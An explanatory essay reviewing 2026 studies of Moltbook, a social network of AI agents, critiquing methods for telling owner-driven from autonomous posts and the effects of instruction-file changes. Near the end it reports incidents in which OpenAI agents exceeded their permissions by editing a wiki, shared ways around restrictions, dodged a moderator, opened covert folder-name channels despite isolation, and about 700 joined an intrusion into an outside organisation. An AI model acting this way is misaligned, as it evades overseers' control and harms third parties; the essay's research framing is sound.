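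An agent gets a personality even if its owner writes nothing, because OpenClaw supplies a default SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default from April 2026, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and includes "Have opinions". If the January version was similar, many agents had instructions that encouraged them to write about who they were, even if their owners had never thought about machine consciousness.

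In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) calls this arrangement "delegated agency", in which people write the instructions and automated systems carry them out while reacting to other agents. That seems a fair description, but it doesn't show where the idea for any particular post came from. When an agent announces a new religion, the idea might have come from its owner that morning, from a file the owner wrote a week earlier, from another agent's post, or from the model.

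### Reading the gaps between posts

Li tried to separate these possibilities by looking at when agents posted. At first, Moltbook's files had agents check the site at intervals of at least four hours. An agent left to its schedule should therefore post fairly regularly, but its owner can prompt it to post at any time.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Here are two agents with five posts each:

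| Agent | Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Irregular | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

For the irregular agent, the differences from the mean are −3.5, −3.5, −3 and 10. Their squares average 33.4, which has a square root of 5.8. Dividing this by the mean of 4 gives a coefficient of 1.4. Both agents post equally often on average, so the coefficient measures only how uneven the gaps are.

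Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and 29.9 percent were in between. These percentages exclude the 82 percent of agents in the data that had posted too rarely to classify.

### Tracing six viral themes

Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes, checked the timing of posts by the agent that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after an outage in early February. Li expected themes that depended on people to fade while owners were reconnecting their agents.

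| Theme | Timing of the first agent | Fall in the theme's share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold | probably human |
| "My human" | unknown | 3.9-fold | suggested by the platform |
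| Secret language | unknown | 1.6-fold | mixed |

Li concludes that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. That is true, but two of the six themes began with an agent whose timing is unknown, and another began with one whose timing was ambiguous.

The falls in popularity are also hard to interpret. All six themes became less common, as one might expect when tens of thousands of new agents join a site and a fashion passes. Li counted a theme as probably human if its share more than halved. "My human" would have met that standard, but Li exempted it because Moltbook's skill file contained similar wording. The same file contained a suggestion to start "a discussion about AI/agent life", which seems a fairly direct invitation to write about consciousness.

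Keyword searches can also misidentify the first post on a topic. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may have had nothing to do with the posts that later made headlines. Li takes the wording of the first Crustafarian post, "63 Prophet seats remain", as a sign of human writing, but language models can easily produce absurd details like this.

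### Does irregular timing mean a person was involved?

If the timing method detects human influence, other signs of human influence should tend to agree with it. Li checked two, the content of the posts (promotional language, for example) and the X accounts of the agents' owners. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li interprets this to mean that the three signals capture different kinds of influence. That may be right, but if so, the other two signals can't confirm that timing captures human influence at all.

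Li therefore relies mainly on the outage. Moltbook shut down after the security breach and restarted on 3 February with every agent logged out. Li writes that human-influenced agents returned first, since 87.7 percent of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that scheduled agents resumed before their owners re-engaged because they needed no reconfiguring, and cites a high autonomous share of 47.9 percent in the days after the restart.

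Li treats both patterns as support for the method, although they point in opposite directions. If every agent had to log in again, a quick return shows that its owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts.

The length of the outage is uncertain too. Li puts it at about 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data show a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, when the site should have been offline according to those times.

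The outage may have created some of the irregularity. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours because the site was down would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the outage. In shorter windows after the restart, the share of agents classed as autonomous was between 39 and 48 percent, about three times the figure for the whole fortnight. Li acknowledges that part of this difference arises because agents have less time to look irregular in a short window.

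Moltbook also changed the schedule while Li was collecting data. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the heartbeat file's interval between checks was cut from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check, for four days on the old schedule and two on the new one, would have a coefficient of variation of 1.2, so following its instructions perfectly would make it look human-influenced.

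An agent's activity can be irregular even when no person is involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study, and 99 had irregular timing. Most were plainly automated, since they acted in rapid bursts separated by pauses. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. This analysis included comments, which Li left out, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

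Brach and colleagues cite another kind of timing evidence, the peak in Moltbook activity during business hours in North America and Europe, which they take as a sign that people often trigger the posts. It probably is, to some extent. But activity could also fall at night for other reasons. OpenClaw can run on an owner's own computer, which may be off at night, and the default AGENTS.md that Wilson and colleagues reprint advises agents to stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent.

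Even a perfect timing test would show only who started a session, not where the ideas in it came from. An owner could write "found a religion about lobsters" in SOUL.md and then leave the agent alone. The agent would post on schedule and count as autonomous, although the religion was the owner's idea. Another owner might type "check Moltbook" at odd hours without suggesting a topic, and that agent would count as human-influenced.

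Li acknowledges that the method could not be tested on posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, and warns that the paper, produced in under three weeks, may still contain errors. There is strong evidence that people posted through agents, but the 54.8 percent figure is much less certain.

### Six changes to Moltbook's files

A more direct approach is to see what happens when the instructions change. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days, and found 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files. They identified six changes in these files and treated each as a natural experiment, comparing behaviour in the days before and after it.

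Three of the changes had these results:

| Date | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on new agents for 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| about 1 March | New heartbeat checklist, including "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | Posts per day on the whole site | 33,868 | 17,616 |

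These effects are large, but Moltbook applied each change to everyone at once. Vaid chose at random which agents would see a cheat, so the other agents showed what would have happened without it. Moltbook's changes have no such comparison, so anything else that happened in the same week could have caused the effects.

After the rule against cryptocurrency posts, such posts fell by 83 percent, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. Other posts must therefore have fallen by 79 percent, from about 35,000 a day to about 7,500, although no rule forbade them. Most of the fall in cryptocurrency posts was probably part of this general decline.

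Moltbook limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Average first-day posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, so nearly all of the fall was in other activity. The new average is still above the limit of three, which suggests that Moltbook didn't enforce the limit strictly or that the researchers counted a "first day" differently. Another research team reports that Moltbook restricted access to its data after 10 February, so some comments from the later period may also be missing.

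On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve puzzles before their posts became visible, and loosened its advice about following other agents. Posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. The researchers can't separate the effects of the two measures. The surge gave the March comparison a high starting point, so some of the later fall may just be the surge ending.

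### Hard limits and soft advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the six changes that hard constraints work but soft guidance doesn't. For example, Moltbook's files had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, yet 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes.

The contrast is less clear than they suggest. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion and the advice not to post "just because it's been a while" were both sentences in a file, and an agent could ignore either. A limit of 100 comments a day, which sounds like a hard constraint, had no visible effect. If a server enforces a limit, it blocks extra comments whether or not the agent tries to comply, so a fall in comments isn't evidence that agents follow instructions.

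The researchers also claim, more narrowly, that agents follow the heartbeat checklist and neglect advice that appears only in reference documents. This is plausible, but the March checklist gives it little support. It made upvoting an explicit step, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. It also made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. The study ended only days after the change, which may have been too soon to see the full effect.

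An example can act as an instruction even if nobody meant it as one. Every sample of posting code in the 41 archived copies used the community called "general", and 63.4 percent of all posts went there. But most of those were automated cryptocurrency posts, and without them the community's share would have been about 23 percent. The code samples probably led to some of the posts in "general", but they weren't the only reason it was so large.

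Zerhoudi and colleagues call the agents' posting volume, spam and upvoting instruction-driven, because these shifted when the files changed. They call the agents' similar self-descriptions, agreeable tone and uniform vocabulary model-driven, because these stayed the same.

The second inference doesn't follow. None of the six changes was mainly about how agents describe themselves or how agreeable they should be, so we wouldn't expect these traits to shift even if instructions controlled them completely. They might come from the model or from the default personality file. The researchers also classed agents' absence from threads they had started as model-driven, though elsewhere they attributed it to a missing step in the checklist. Showing that a behaviour comes from the model would require changing the model while keeping the files the same.

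### How many people were there?

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether any owner ran a bot farm. Li found four accounts that wrote 32.4 percent of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running all four as a bot farm. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 8 of 106,916 linked X accounts controlled more than one agent, and conclude that there were no bot farms.

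Both sets of figures could be right, because Moltbook required owners to verify each agent through X, and someone who wanted four agents could open four X accounts. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 71.1 percent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median number of followers was zero. 10a Labs also found coordinated campaigns on Moltbook, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. Thousands of unconnected owners are unlikely to have produced that campaign.

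The bot farm is also a problem for the timing method. Li's classification uses only posts, so it largely misses accounts that write comments. A person who used a simple script to post at fixed intervals would also look more autonomous than almost any real agent.

### Changing one file at a time

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University put 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, which let them control the agents' instructions, as observers of the site could not. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions, and all had the same heartbeat checklist. The control used OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other 12, four differed from it in SOUL.md, four in the underlying model, and four in AGENTS.md.

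| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 92 | 7.8 |
| Oracle | Personality: brief and cryptic | 9 | 0 |
| Explainer | Personality: thorough and warm | 261 | 6.2 |
| Contrarian | Personality: challenges consensus | 122 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0 |
| Four rule-file agents | Autonomy and memory | 66 to 93 | 5.0 to 18.6 |

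The personality file had the largest effect on length, but this was a result of following instructions rather than emergent behaviour. Oracle's file included the statement that one precise sentence beats a paragraph.

Two agents, Oracle and the GPT 5.4 agent, never asked a question. Oracle's personality file contained the line "Never ask questions". The GPT 5.4 agent had the default file, which contains no such rule, so its lack of questions was probably a default from the model's training. Someone reading their posts on Moltbook could not tell which agent was following its owner's instructions.

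The rule files had less predictable effects. An agent called Ghost, which had no memory of earlier sessions, was instructed to be cautious, prefer short responses and think carefully before joining new communities. It wrote slightly more per comment than the control and took part in 11 communities, more than any other agent. Sentinel, which had the same cautious rules but a working memory, took part in only four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without memory an agent can't form a habit of returning to the same places.

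The other pair doesn't fit this explanation. Of the two agents with permission to act freely, the one without memory visited five communities and the one with memory visited eight. The effect of memory might depend on the rules about caution. The difference might also be chance, because there was only one agent for each combination. Chance might explain the other differences in the table too, though it is unlikely to explain one as large as 9 words against 261, which matches the instructions in the files.

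The researchers also varied the prompt that started each session. They asked the control to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", but asked the four model agents only to engage with the platform. Comparisons among those four are therefore less confounded than comparisons between them and the control.

### What owners supplied, and what they didn't

A personality file records only part of an owner's influence, so Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. All of the agents posted on a regular schedule, though the study used a different standard of regularity from Li's.

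Nearly all the surveyed owners had changed their agent's set-up, and about two thirds did so at least weekly. More than half had supplied material of their own, and 45 percent had given the agent a persona. So an agent that posts regularly may still have an owner who keeps intervening.

One owner had given his agent material on theology, sects, slug biology and a pseudo-religion he had invented, but was surprised when it developed themes that he had "never explicitly told it" about. Similarly, in Smallville, the researchers supplied the idea of a Valentine's Day party but not the guest list. If Crustafarianism began the same way, the owner could have supplied the subject and the model could have developed the doctrine, so the religion would not be simply human or autonomous.

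Another owner's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". That may be accurate, but the owner had configured the model that wrote it, so it isn't independent evidence.

The interviews can show what kinds of influence exist, but not how common they are. Lai and colleagues chose most of the owners because their agents' output was unusually distinctive, and all 11 interviewees were men. Moltbook also doesn't record whether owners drafted or edited posts.

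The researchers found a better candidate for emergent behaviour in 13.5 million posts and comments posted over nearly five months. They measured how much an agent's posts within a week differed from each other, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts typically score about 0.89. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and Moltbook agents 0.49. Agents' scores also tended to fall during their first weeks on the site, regardless of when they joined, but Reddit users' scores did not. Agents also became slightly more similar to each other.

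No agents in these studies were instructed to become repetitive, and some owners tried to stop it. But this doesn't show that contact between agents was the cause. An agent that keeps rereading its own notes might become repetitive in the same way without any contact with other agents. Separating the two possible causes would require running similar agents with and without access to other agents' posts.

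### Agents with something to do

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the form of a social network without the function. In their data, 91.4 percent of authors never commented in their own threads, and in 85.6 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, instead attributes this lack of interaction to the agents having no shared task that required them to work together.

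Simon, who has studied how people communicate during disasters, compares Moltbook with two incidents involving OpenAI's agents later in 2026. In one, agents doing timed research tasks were only allowed to read the web, but found a way to edit a disused German programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ".

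In the other incident, about 1,200 agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from each other. One noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that others could read the folder names. Within hours, more than fifty agents were using folder names to exchange messages. They developed conventions for replying and for vetoing each other's actions, and one agent began directing hundreds of others. About 700 took part in a several-day intrusion into an outside organisation's systems.

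These are much stronger examples of organisation than anything in the studies of Moltbook. OpenAI had given the agents no approved way to communicate, so they had to improvise a channel and the rules for using it. Simon suggests that agents behave like people in a disaster, who organise when they face a pressing problem and have lost their usual means of communication.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Simon worked from published reports because most of the agents' transcripts are not public, and the investigators warned that their automated analysis might overstate the coordination. The two groups also differed in much more than whether they had a task. Moltbook's agents ran on many models for many owners, while the agents in both incidents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI has proposed that the tendency to open unauthorised channels came from training its models to work in groups. If so,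 instructions still helped to organise the agents, but through the training procedure rather than the prompt.

Simon also cites Zerhoudi and colleagues as conceding that Moltbook's emptiness goes away when the instructions change, but their results don't go that far. After the files changed, the amount agents posted shifted sharply, but agents were no more likely to return to threads they had started.

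A shared task is not always enough, either. Simon mentions Silo-Bench, a set of problems that agents can solve only by combining information that each holds separately. In more than 1,600 runs, agents communicated actively but often failed to combine what they knew, and groups of fifty or more solved none of the hardest problems. Simon presents the importance of a pressing task as a hypothesis, and notes that a direct test would have to vary the pressure on otherwise comparable groups. On Moltbook, that would mean giving some agents a problem they could solve only together, without changing their models or personality files.
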